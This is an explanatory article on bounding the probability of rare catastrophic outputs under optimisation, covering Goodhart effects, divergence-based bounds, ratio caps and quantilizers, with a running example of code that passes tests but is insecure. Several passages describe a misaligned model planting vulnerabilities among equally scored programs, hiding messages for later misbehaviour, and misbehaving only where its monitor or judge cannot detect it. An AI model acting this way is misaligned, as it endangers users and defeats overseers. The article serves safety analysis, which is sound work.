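# Bounding the probability of rare catastrophic outputs under search and optimisation pressure

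## The problem and its terms

An AI system that works by optimisation generates candidate outputs, scores them, and either returns the high scorers or learns to produce more outputs like them. The score is almost always a proxy for something the system's designers cannot measure directly. For example, a program that passes its tests may still be unsafe to run. The gap between the score and what it stands for usually does little harm, but it can do great harm when a few outputs score well and would be catastrophic, because harder search may make those outputs more frequent. Research on bounding the probability of rare catastrophic outputs looks for upper limits on that frequency and for optimisers that stay within them.

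The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, separate several mechanisms behind it. Regressional Goodhart is mild. If the score is the true value plus noise, the true value of the selected outputs will be a little lower than their score. Other mechanisms are abrupt. In extremal Goodhart, strong optimisation can reach outputs unlike any on which the score and the true value used to agree. In adversarial Goodhart, an intelligent agent can manipulate the score on purpose. These two need not appear while optimisation is weak, so good behaviour under light search provides little evidence about behaviour under heavy search. They illustrate the remedy with a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple.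 A random pick is very likely safe, while picking as hard as possible by some flawed standard might always select the rotten one.

### A coding model and its tests

Suppose a company uses a language model to write programs and scores each program with a suite of tests. The model's probability distribution over programs before any selection or further training is the *reference policy*, also called the base policy or base distribution. It is the starting point for measuring how far optimisation has moved the system. The test score is the *proxy reward*, the only signal used in optimisation. A program's true value also depends on properties the tests don't measure, including whether an attacker can break into it.

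The *harm set* is the set of outputs that would be catastrophic, here the programs that pass every test and contain a serious vulnerability. A program belongs to it even if nobody could recognise the flaw. The *base rate*, written p, is the probability that the reference policy produces a program in the harm set, here one in a million. The *harm probability* is the probability that the optimised system, which is the one people use, produces such a program.

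The base rate is an average over the tasks that users bring. A rate of one in a million could mean that every task has the same one-in-a-million chance of yielding a vulnerable program, or that one task in a million yields one every time. Over a stream of new tasks, vulnerable programs appear at the same rate in both cases. If someone submits a single task repeatedly, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance in the first case, but in the second either every attempt yields a vulnerable program or none does.

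One in a million is a stylised figure for catastrophic flaws, and ordinary security flaws are far more common. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) drew 100 programs from each of 32 models on each of 119 tasks and ran both functional tests and attacks on them. For the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The tasks all involve some security-relevant operation, so this share should be lower in everyday programming. An older system did much worse on whole software projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a coding agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet solved 57% of the tasks, but 79.3% of those working solutions were insecure. These studies show that programs can pass functional tests and still be insecure, but they don't measure the probability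 of a flaw that would bring down a hospital or a power grid.

### What selection does to a rare flaw

If practically every program passes, the scores are effectively equal, so choosing by score amounts to choosing at random, and the probability of harm stays at p however many candidates the optimiser examines. More generally, selection does not change the frequency of harm whenever the share of harmful outputs is the same at every score level and the choice depends only on the score.

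A small correction applies when many programs fail the tests. Vulnerable programs pass by definition, so if only one program in ten passes, discarding the failures raises the frequency of vulnerable programs tenfold, to one in 100,000. Once only passing programs remain, further search by test score does not change that frequency.

Harmful programs may also score higher than harmless ones. For example, if the tests also measure speed, a program that skips its security checks may score higher because it runs faster. If vulnerable programs outscore all others, an optimiser that draws N programs and keeps the best will return a vulnerable one whenever it draws one, even though it selects only for score. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a single draw is vulnerable. If p is one in a million, the probability is about one in 10,000 with 100 draws, 1% with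 10,000 draws and 63% with a million draws.

The last possibility requires no difference in scores. A model may choose among programs that would all pass, and a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) may choose by its own standard. If it can find a vulnerable passing program for every task and prefers such programs, the harm probability is one. An honest model with the same abilities and the same perfect test scores might have produced such programs once in a million outputs, but that rate puts no limit on how often the misaligned model produces them. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this the exploitable search problem. Its examples include correct solutions that make future exploits possible or carry hidden messages for later misbehaviour.

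### Blind and misled rewards

A reward is *blind* to harm if it scores harmful outputs and their harmless counterparts equally, and *misled* if it scores the harmful ones higher. Under the same blind reward, the choice among tied outputs may be random or deliberate, so inspecting the tests cannot show which it is.

Coding experiments give examples of blindness, where programs that differ greatly in security get the same test score. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write network software, gave them functional tests to run, and then attacked the results. One model, Kimi-2.6, wrote three programs for reassembling fragmented network data. All three passed the full public test suite, yet 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded, because the programs joined the fragments without checking whether they overlapped. When the model also received a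 full security specification, its new programs passed the same tests and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

A reward can favour unsafe outputs when the safer ones are too strict. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a task in which an insecure program works but lets an attacker inject extra lines into a web header. When the models also received documentation about such weaknesses, four of five programs blocked the attack but also rejected valid language lists, so they failed the functional tests. Selecting by those tests would keep the insecure program and discard the four that blocked the attack.

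It is harder to establish whether pressure from tests can make a model's code less secure. Li and colleagues report that attacks on web-forwarding programs written by MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to run and 42% when it had them. They suggest that repairing code to pass the tests introduced new weaknesses. But each figure is based on about twelve attack runs, so the difference may be only two successful attacks. The result illustrates the mechanism but is hardly evidence of how large the effect is.

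The distinction matters because different bounds need different assumptions. The claim that selection leaves the probability of harm at p assumes a blind reward and a selector with no preferences of its own. Forcing a system to choose at random among equally good solutions removes the need for the second assumption but keeps a version of the first, that enough of the top-scoring programs are harmless. Under a misled reward, the top-scoring programs may all be vulnerable, in which case choosing among them at random doesn't help.

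A *ratio cap* requires neither assumption. It limits how many times likelier any output can become than it was under the reference policy. With a cap of 100 and a base rate of one in a million, the harm probability cannot exceed one in 10,000, whether the reward is blind or misled and regardless of the model's preferences. This bound requires that p is the reference policy's true base rate and that the cap holds for the distribution from which the delivered programs come.

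### From one output to a deployment

Training usually maximises average reward, which is poorly suited to controlling something that happens once in a million outputs. If scores range from 0 to 1 and one program in a million is vulnerable, removing every vulnerable program would raise the average by at most one millionth, even if the tests had given each of them a zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an evaluator would need to score about ten billion programs to reduce the sampling error to that size. If the reward does not detect the vulnerabilities at all, removing them makes no difference to the average that any sample could reveal.

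Deployment then multiplies the opportunities. If a system produces M outputs independently, each harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p)^M,

and the expected number of harmful outputs is Mp. At p = 10⁻⁶, a million outputs yield one expected failure and a 63% chance of at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, work through the same numbers and round the chance to 1, which is in fact the expected count. For ten million outputs the distinction hardly matters: they yield ten expected failures, and the chance of escaping all of them is about one in 22,000. A training run that sampled 100,000 programs, by contrast, would have had only a 9.5% chance of containing even one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from a non-profit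 research group, makes the same observation about systems that deceive their developers: a constant probability of acting catastrophically can be too low to surface in training and still high enough that the act eventually happens in use.

Real queries differ in risk, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability p_i and computes the aggregate risk as 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where the product runs over all queries in the deployment. Much of this risk often comes from the few riskiest queries. An evaluation set of hundreds or thousands of queries may contain none of these, whereas deployed models process billions of queries a day.

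Both formulas treat outputs as independent draws. If failures cluster, for instance because thousands of customers install the same program, the expected number of failures stays at Mp, but the chance of none is higher, and when failures do occur, there are more of them on average. The independence assumption does not hold at all if a model's failures are strategically timed.

Current models, at least small ones, clearly have such tails. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without using any tricks to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely next word each time, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These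 increases may be somewhat overstated, because a classifier labelled the answers and even a very low rate of false positives adds up over 10,000 samples. Requests for openly harmful material are also very different from ordinary coding tasks.

### High and low stakes

The acceptable probability of harm depends on how bad a single failure would be. In a *high-stakes* setting, one harmful output is catastrophic, so the quantity to control is the probability that any occur. The Alignment Research Center uses "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. It considers a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian undesirable but not catastrophic. If a vulnerable program would run a national power grid, a base rate of one in a million is too high for ten million programs, because about ten would be vulnerable. Keeping the chance of any failure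 below 1% would require a harm probability of about one in a billion per program.

In a *low-stakes* setting, no small number of outputs matters much, and developers can notice problems and retrain the system before the damage becomes irreversible. The total harm matters most, and it is roughly the expected number of failures times the harm from each. For example, ten flawed programs among ten million internal tools would be negligible compared with the ordinary bugs.

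Failures can still accumulate, and a model choosing among equally rewarded programs can pick ones whose failures combine. For example, a hundred minor weaknesses, each tolerable and in a different tool, may together give an attacker a path through the whole network. UK AISI notes that research on supervising outputs too difficult for humans to judge directly typically aims at guarantees for settings where individual failures are not catastrophic, and that those guarantees do not rule out this kind of exploitation.

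### Two quantities to bound

Every guarantee about the harm probability depends on a base rate and a limit on how much optimisation can multiply it, which inequalities combine into an upper bound. If the target is one in a billion and the optimiser may make harmful outputs up to 1,000 times more frequent, the base rate must be no higher than one in a trillion.

The probability p is hard to estimate because the event is rare. If p is one in a million, a million samples from the reference policy would contain no vulnerable program 37% of the time. The rarity may also be deliberate. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* warns that a system trying to subvert supervision may act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. Estimating p also requires a *harm judge*, meaning a classifier, model or person that labels outputs harmful or harmless, and a judge can measure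 only the part of the harm set it can detect. The Alignment Research Center concedes that a deceptive model could act catastrophically while appearing benign if it knows which catastrophic actions its judge has no chance of detecting.

Developers can limit the multiplication partly through design, by deciding how hard to search and how far to let training move the model. The limit is relative to the reference policy they choose. In the coding example, an honest model's probability of harm, p, would have to be multiplied by a million for harm to become certain, and a cap of 100 rules that out. If the reference policy is a misaligned model that plants vulnerabilities whenever it can, the base rate is already near one, and the same cap would let it continue.

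## How much optimisation can multiply a small probability

A ratio cap limits every output separately, which most training methods don't do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat models on people's judgements, developers typically penalise the KL divergence between the model in training and the model they started from. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the hope that errors in the reward should do limited damage if the model stays close to where it started. But KL divergence is an average and can stay moderate while a few outputs become vastly more likely, so how well a limit on distance contains a rare catastrophe depends heavily on how the distance is measured.

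Let P be the reference policy, Q the optimised policy and B the harm set, so that P(B) is the base rate and Q(B) is the harm probability. A *change-of-measure inequality* uses P(B) and a distance between P and Q to set an upper limit on Q(B). Like the ratio cap, this limit holds regardless of the reward and the model's motives.

### Measuring the distance

The measures below all compare Q with P through the ratio r(y) = Q(y)/P(y), the factor by which optimisation has multiplied the probability of output y. E_P and E_Q are averages over outputs drawn from P and from Q.

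- A *ratio cap* is a number C such that r(y) ≤ C for every output y.
- The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1, is D_α = log(E_P[r^α]) / (α − 1).
- The *chi-squared divergence* is χ² = E_P[r²] − 1.
- The *KL divergence* is KL = E_Q[log r].
- The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between Q(A) and P(A) over all sets of outputs A.

Logarithms here are natural, so their unit is the nat. A log ratio of 10 nats corresponds to a ratio of e^10, or about 22,026.

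*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that D_α never falls as α rises. D_α approaches KL as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at order 2, and approaches the log of the smallest valid ratio cap as α grows without limit. A limit of 10 nats is therefore loosest when it applies to KL and strictest when it applies to the log of the ratio cap. The definition in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) includes an extra division by α, so its value at order 2 is half the one used here.

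### From a distance to a bound

The ratio cap needs one line. Adding up Q(y) ≤ C·P(y) over the outputs in B gives

Q(B) ≤ C·P(B).

For Rényi divergence, write Q(B) as an average under P, namely E_P[r·1_B], where 1_B is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product by a product of two power averages, provided that the reciprocals of the two exponents add up to 1. With exponents α and α/(α − 1), it gives

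Q(B) ≤ (E_P[r^α])^(1/α) · P(B)^((α − 1)/α).

The second factor is simple because raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing. By definition E_P[r^α] equals exp((α − 1)·D_α), so

Q(B) ≤ (exp(D_α)·P(B))^((α − 1)/α).

As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound approaches the ratio-cap formula. At α = 2 the exponent is one half, and the square root of a tiny number is much larger than the number itself.

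The same argument covers harm that comes in degrees. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) includes a proof for any non-negative function in place of 1_B. If h(y) is the damage from output y, the order-2 bound is E_Q[h] ≤ √(exp(D_2)·E_P[h²]). This bound requires the average squared damage under the reference policy, which a few very severe outputs can dominate. With a ratio cap of C, the bound is E_Q[h] ≤ C·E_P[h], which requires only the average damage.

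Hölder's inequality is useless at order 1, where the exponent is zero and the bound is 1. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive the KL bound by another route. They discard everything about an output except whether it is harmful, which reduces P and Q to two biased coins that land on "harmful" with probabilities p = P(B) and q = Q(B). The data-processing inequality states that discarding information cannot move two distributions further apart, so the KL divergence between the coins is at most that between the policies:

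q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL.

On the left, q·log q + (1 − q)·log(1 − q) is never below −log 2, its value for a fair coin, and −(1 − q)·log(1 − p) is never negative. The left side is therefore at least q·log(1/p) − log 2, and rearranging gives

Q(B) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/P(B)).

The base rate now enters only through its logarithm. The log 2 keeps the formula short but spoils it for small budgets: at P(B) = 10⁻⁹ the bound never falls below 3.3%, even when KL is zero and the two policies are identical. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities*, give a version with a free positive number c:

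Q(B) ≤ (KL + log(1 + P(B)·(e^c − 1))) / c.

Choosing c = log(1/P(B)) essentially recovers the log 2 formula, but a smaller c gives a tighter bound when KL is small. With KL at 0.01 nats, the best c is about 13.6 and the bound is 8 in 10,000, which is still about 800,000 times the base rate.

Reducing the policies to two coins also works for the chi-squared divergence, where it gives Q(B) ≤ P(B) + √(P(B)·(1 − P(B))·χ²). For rare events this is nearly the same as the order-2 Rényi bound. Total variation gives Q(B) ≤ P(B) + TV by definition. Because the distance is added to the base rate instead of multiplying it, this bound can keep the probability of harm below one in a million only if the total variation distance is also below one in a million, which means optimisation has hardly changed the model.

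### Ten nats and a one-in-a-billion event

Suppose the base rate is 10⁻⁹ and the budget is 10 nats. If the budget limits the log of the maximum ratio between optimised and base probabilities, the harm probability is at most 22,026 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. If it limits the Rényi divergence of order 2, the bound is the square root of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 4.7 × 10⁻³, or about one output in 213. If it limits the KL divergence, the bound is (10 + 0.69)/20.72, or about 0.52, so more than half of all outputs could be catastrophic.

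A lower base rate helps very unequally. These are the upper bounds on the harm probability for the same 10 nats:

| Base rate | Ratio cap | Rényi, order 2 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻² | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.52 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.39 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.31 |

Making the harm a thousand times rarer under the reference policy lowers the ratio-cap bound a thousandfold and the order-2 Rényi bound about 32-fold. The KL bound barely changes, and the base rate would have to be around 10⁻⁴⁶⁴ to bring it down to 1%. Bounds from other Rényi orders fall between the KL and ratio-cap bounds. At a base rate of 10⁻⁹, a divergence of 10 nats gives a bound of 2.8% at order 1.5 and 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ at order 5.

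### A policy that reaches the KL limit

One might suspect that the KL bound is weak only because its proof is wasteful. A simple policy rules this out. It tosses a coin. On heads it draws a harmful output, choosing among them in proportion to their probabilities under P. On tails it draws a harmless output in the same way. Within each group the ratio r is constant, so reducing the policies to two coins loses nothing, and the KL divergence is exactly

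0.5·log(0.5/10⁻⁹) + 0.5·log(0.5/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10.02 − 0.35 = 9.67 nats.

This policy causes a catastrophe half the time and stays within the budget. Biasing the coin until the policy uses all 10 nats raises the harm probability to 0.516, which matches the bound to three decimal places. Other choices of bias reach the ratio-cap bound and the order-2 bound almost exactly, so the differences in the table reflect real differences in how much harm each constraint allows. Liu and colleagues point out that, in general, no bound based only on P(B) and the divergence can improve on the reduction to two coins.

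The fair-coin policy makes each harmful output 500 million times likelier. The logarithm of that ratio is 20 nats, and KL gives this logarithm a weight of only one half, because only half of the policy's outputs are harmful. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio under Q before taking the logarithm, so the large ratio dominates the average. For this policy it is 19.3 nats, nearly double the budget, and the log of the policy's ratio cap is 20.0.

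The KL divergence is even smaller when harmful outputs make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose a policy copies the reference except that, a small fraction ε of the time, it produces something to which the reference assigns probability p. Kwa and colleagues approximate its divergence as ε·log(ε/p). Catastrophe in 1% of outputs, ten million times the base rate of 10⁻⁹, therefore gives a divergence of about 0.16 nats. In a more extreme example, they searched for a token sequence that a reward model scores highly and found one that Llama 2-chat would produce with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that gives this output 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama 2-chat has a KL divergence of only 13.35 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of KL penalties under heavy-tailed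 rewards to the same averaging and proposes Rényi limits instead.

The measures agree when harm is certain. Van Erven and Harremoës show that restricting P to a set A, so that every draw comes from A, gives a divergence from P of log(1/P(A)) at every order. If harm has probability 10⁻⁹ under P, a policy that always causes it is therefore 20.7 nats from P by every measure from KL to the ratio cap. The measures differ when the limit is lower. At half that many nats, a KL limit allows harm a little over half the time, but a ratio cap allows its probability to rise only to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

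### Choosing the order for a given policy

The comparison so far fixes the budget and varies the measure. A developer who already has a particular Q can instead compute its Rényi divergence at many orders and keep the smallest bound, which is how Dupuis and colleagues state their result. The best order is often in the middle. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) explains that as α approaches 1, the divergence shrinks, which tightens the bound, but the bound's exponent also shrinks, which loosens it.

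Suppose a single score describes each output, the scores follow a standard normal distribution under P, and optimisation raises their mean by two standard deviations to give Q. The KL divergence is then 2 nats, and the Rényi divergence of order α is 2α nats. For an event with a base rate of 10⁻⁹, the KL bound is 13%, and the Rényi bound is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ at order 2, 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ at order 3.2 and 52% at order 10. No ratio cap exists, because the ratio of Q to P grows without limit as the score rises. Among events with that base rate, the extreme upper tail is the most probable under Q, at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A Rényi bound of moderate order can therefore be close to the true probability even when no ratio cap exists.

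### Conditions for using the bounds

These inequalities are theorems, so when a bound fails in practice, at least one of its inputs was wrong or applied to the wrong distribution.

Dupuis and colleagues note that their bound is informative only while the KL budget stays below log(1/P(B)), where P(B) is the base rate of the event. That threshold is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event, but only 2 nats for an ordinary security flaw with a base rate of 13%. With a budget above 2 nats, a policy that always produces the flaw is within the budget.

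The base rate must also be right, because the bound under a ratio cap is proportional to it. If the true rate is 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁹, the bound rises from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻³. If a developer draws a million outputs from the reference policy and finds none harmful, a base rate of three in a million is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence. With a cap of 22,026, that rate gives a bound of 6.6%. The base rate is less certain when the reference policy is itself a model learned from data, because the data may contain harm that nobody has looked for.

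#### The limit must hold for the deployed policy

A KL penalty in training does not guarantee a particular final KL divergence, so developers have to measure it. Their measurement can miss the outputs that matter. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that theory usually treats KL as an exact average, whereas practitioners estimate it from samples and commonly clip the log ratios so that rare, extreme ones do not destabilise training. More data does not remove the error that clipping introduces. If a developer clips log ratios at 5, for example, the measured KL of the fair-coin policy is 2.15 nats instead of 9.67.

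It also matters whether KL divergence is measured per token (a word or piece of a word) or over a whole output. Kwa and colleagues define the KL divergence of a language model as an average over the states it visits, which are the points at which it chooses the next token. An average of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over an output of 1,000 tokens.

Ratio caps are also hard to verify by sampling. For any threshold γ,

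Q(B) ≤ γ·P(B) + Q(r > γ).

The proof splits the harmful outputs into two groups. Those with ratios up to γ contribute at most γ·P(B), and the rest cannot be more frequent than all outputs with ratios above γ. Liu and colleagues tighten the last term by accounting for how far the ratios exceed γ. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 outputs from Q, computes each one's probability under both models and finds no ratio above 22,026. At 95% confidence, outputs with higher ratios could still make up 3 in 10,000. The bound for a one-in-a-billion event is then 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, about fifteen times what it would be if no output could exceed that ratio. Building the cap into the sampling method rules out such outputs.

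#### Averages over prompts and harm spread over many outputs

Suppose optimisation leaves the model unchanged on 1,999 of every 2,000 prompts and makes it always harmful on the remaining one. If the base rate of harm is 10⁻⁹ on every prompt, the KL divergence averages about 0.01 nats. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that their inequality remains valid when one averages both the divergences and the probabilities, so it still gives a correct bound on the average harm probability, which here is one in 2,000. That bound doesn't protect anyone who submits the affected prompt, because they receive a harmful output every time. For ratio caps, averaging the log caps is a mistake. Here it would imply that the average harm probability rises 1% above the base rate, when it actually rises 500,000-fold. Zhang and colleagues therefore state their limits for every prompt.

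Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergences add up over independent draws, so a hundred outputs from one policy at 10 nats each make 1,000 nats. If a single output is enough to cause the harm, the per-output bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ applies to each of the hundred, so the expected number of harmful outputs is at most 0.0022. The 1,000-nat total matters only when the harm comes from a combination of outputs, such as minor weaknesses that accumulate. The joint bound is then informative only if the reference policy produces a harmful combination with probability below e^−1000.

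#### Selection after the limit

A bound on Q does not cover what people do with Q's outputs. If a user draws N programs from Q and keeps one, that program is harmful only if at least one of the N is, so the probability of harm is at most N·Q(B). With 1,000 draws, a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ on Q(B) becomes a bound of 2.2%. More generally, ratio caps multiply, so a cap of 100 in training followed by a cap of 10 in selection gives an overall cap of 1,000. Two Rényi limits at order 2 do not in general yield another at order 2, because *Renyi Differential Privacy* gives only a weak triangle inequality, which links divergences of different orders.

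KL limits give little protection here. A policy that is harmful once in a thousand outputs, when the base rate is one in a billion, can have a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If harmful outputs score highest, users who draw 1,000 outputs from this policy and keep the best-scoring one will get a harmful output 63% of the time.

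## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the best fraction

A *quantilizer* builds a ratio cap into how it selects outputs. It ranks the outputs of the reference policy by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and returns one of those at random. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, and wrote it up for a workshop in 2016. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of her results, suggests a reference policy that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. With this policy, the quantilizer is a compromise between copying a person and maximising the proxy reward.

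### How a quantilizer selects

The fraction q is a share of the probability under the reference policy P, not of the number of distinct outputs. The top fraction starts with the highest-scoring output and continues down the ranking until the probabilities under P total q. Each output y that fits entirely within this fraction gets probability P(y)/q, an output that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability, and outputs below it get none. If q is 0.1 and the two best programs have probabilities 0.06 and 0.08 under P, the quantilizer returns the best program 60% of the time and the second-best 40% of the time, because only 0.04 of the second program's 0.08 fits into the top tenth.

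When q = 1, the quantilizer is the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it always returns the highest-scoring output the reference policy can produce.

A quantilizer needs a rule for outputs with tied rewards. One version of the definition divides the remaining probability among tied outputs in proportion to P. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) allows any order among them. The difference matters when the reward doesn't distinguish harmful outputs from safe ones. If every program passes every test, the proportional rule reproduces the reference policy, so the harm probability stays at p. If a misaligned model orders the ties instead, it can put vulnerable programs first and raise the harm probability to p/q.

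A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing n outputs from P, ranking them and picking at random among the best k. The approximation affects which outputs count as the best, but the cap still holds exactly, with k/n in place of q. Each draw has probability P(y) of being the output y, and the selector returns any particular draw with a probability of at most 1/k, so

Q(y) ≤ n·P(y)·(1/k).

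Picking one of the best ten out of 1,000 programs therefore makes no program more than 100 times likelier.

Sampling takes too much computation when q is tiny. At q = 10⁻⁹, each output would take at least a billion draws. The developer would have to find high scorers by search or training instead, and neither automatically enforces the cap. One possible compromise is to train the system against an adversary that looks for harmful outputs the system produces too often. The resulting bound covers only the harmful outputs that the adversary can learn to find.

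### The bound on expected cost

Let c(y) be the cost of output y, with c(y) ≥ 0. Because a quantilizer never gives an output more than P(y)/q,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ (P(y)/q)·c(y) = E_P[c]/q.

A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. MIRI gives the factors as 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. The inequality holds for every non-negative cost function, so developers don't need to know what the costs are, or even to have thought of them.

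For the harm probability, this is the ratio-cap bound with C = 1/q, so Q(B) ≤ p/q. With q = 0.01, a base rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. The rate reaches that limit if all the vulnerable programs score in the top 1%, and falls to zero if none do. In a deployment of ten million programs, the expected number of vulnerable ones could rise from 10 to 1,000.

The bound is useless once q is as small as p. If q is one in a million and the vulnerable programs score highest, they fill the whole top fraction, so the quantilizer always returns a vulnerable one.

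A policy that satisfies the cost bound for every cost function must also respect the ratio cap. Suppose it gave some output y* a probability above P(y*)/q, and that the cost is 1 for y* and 0 for every other output. The expected cost would then be P(y*) under the reference policy and more than P(y*)/q under the new one, which breaks the bound. A developer who doesn't know the cost function therefore has to cap each output's probability separately to guarantee that expected cost rises by at most a factor of 1/q.

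### Why no policy under the same cap scores higher

Taylor's second result is that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of all policies that respect the cap. The cap limits the probability of each output y to P(y)/q. These limits add up to 1/q, while a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. The quantilizer gives the best output its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. Any other policy that respects the cap gives some output less than its maximum while giving probability to a worse one. Moving some probability from the worse output to the better one would raise the expected proxy reward without breaking the cap.

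Other ways of combining imitation with optimisation can lose the guarantee. For example, an agent might score each output by its proxy reward plus a bonus for being likely under P, and always return the output with the highest score. Carey points out that such an agent puts all its probability on one output, so its worst-case loss grows without limit as the number of possible outputs increases. If P gives the chosen output a probability of one in a hundred million, the agent makes that output a hundred million times more likely.

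A worst-case calculation shows what q trades off. Suppose the true value of an output is its proxy reward U minus an unknown non-negative cost, whose average under the reference policy is at most k. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

E_Q[U] − k/q.

Lowering q raises both the first term and the possible loss. For example, suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy and k is 0.005. The average score of the top fraction is 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q. It is highest at q = 0.1, where it is 0.90. The reference policy guarantees 0.495, as does a quantilizer with q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 the guarantee is about −4. If k is above 0.5, no choice of q guarantees a positive value, and returning no output is safer.

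### The argument for quantilizing and its premises

The case for using a quantilizer rests on three premises: the unknown part of an output's value can only be a cost, this cost is tolerable on average under the reference policy, and good outputs are common enough for a quantilizer with a moderate q to find them. Each premise can fail, but if all three hold, some q gives a high proxy reward at a tolerable expected cost.

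#### Unknown effects may also be beneficial

Carey replaces the unknown cost with an unknown reward that may be positive or negative, and assumes only that its average under the reference policy is at least −k. If the unknown reward can never exceed some number c, the guarantee falls to

E_Q[U] − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q.

The new term appears because hidden benefits in ordinary outputs can offset hidden harms in the high-scoring ones. The average under the reference policy then looks acceptable, but the quantilizer discards the beneficial outputs and keeps the harmful ones. In the example above, a c of 0.01 lowers the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee from 0.90 to 0.81.

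If the unknown reward has no upper or lower limit, every quantilizer with q below 1 loses its guarantee. The outputs that selection makes more frequent could be arbitrarily harmful, because equally large benefits in the outputs it makes less frequent could offset that harm under the reference policy. Only exact imitation is then safe in the worst case. If the unknown reward has a lower limit but no upper one, Carey finds that the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation. The possible loss from optimising is then limited, so a compromise between the two does not improve the guarantee.

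Real actions may well be of the unlimited kind, because a small everyday choice can have enormous indirect effects, good and bad, that nearly cancel on average. A quantilizer might keep most of the bad effects without the good ones. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

This objection concerns the net value of the quantilizer's actions. The bound of p/q on the probability of harm still holds, because the indicator of a harmful output is never negative. A developer who wants only to keep catastrophes rare can use this bound without assuming anything about hidden benefits.

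#### The reference policy may already cost too much

Carey expects the average hidden cost to be small because a competent teacher who leaves a requirement out of the reward will still follow it when demonstrating the task. This argument is plausible for requirements that come up all the time, but much weaker for rare catastrophes, which a thousand demonstrations would almost certainly not include.

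The average harm may also be large even though harm is rare. Suppose a vulnerable program does a million times as much harm as an ordinary good program does good. If the reference policy produces one vulnerable program in a million, the average harm per program equals the value of a good program. A 0.01-quantilizer could then do a hundred times that much harm per program on average. The choice of reference policy therefore matters a great deal, as MIRI acknowledges.

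#### Good outputs may be too rare, or high scores too costly

Suppose 1% of programs are excellent, one in a million gets a still higher score by exploiting a bug in the tests, and the rest are mediocre. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns an excellent program only 2% of the time. With q = 0.01 it almost always returns an excellent program, but it returns an exploit one time in 10,000. With q = 10⁻⁶ it returns only exploits. The method needs a range of q for which the top fraction excludes most mediocre outputs and still includes many more good outputs than harmful ones. If excellent programs were as rare as exploits, there would be no such range.

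In some tasks, high scores and serious harm always occur together. If a program can reach the top score only by skipping its security checks, a quantilizer with any small q selects insecure programs, and one with a large q gives up most of the improvement. In such tasks, the proxy reward needs to be replaced.

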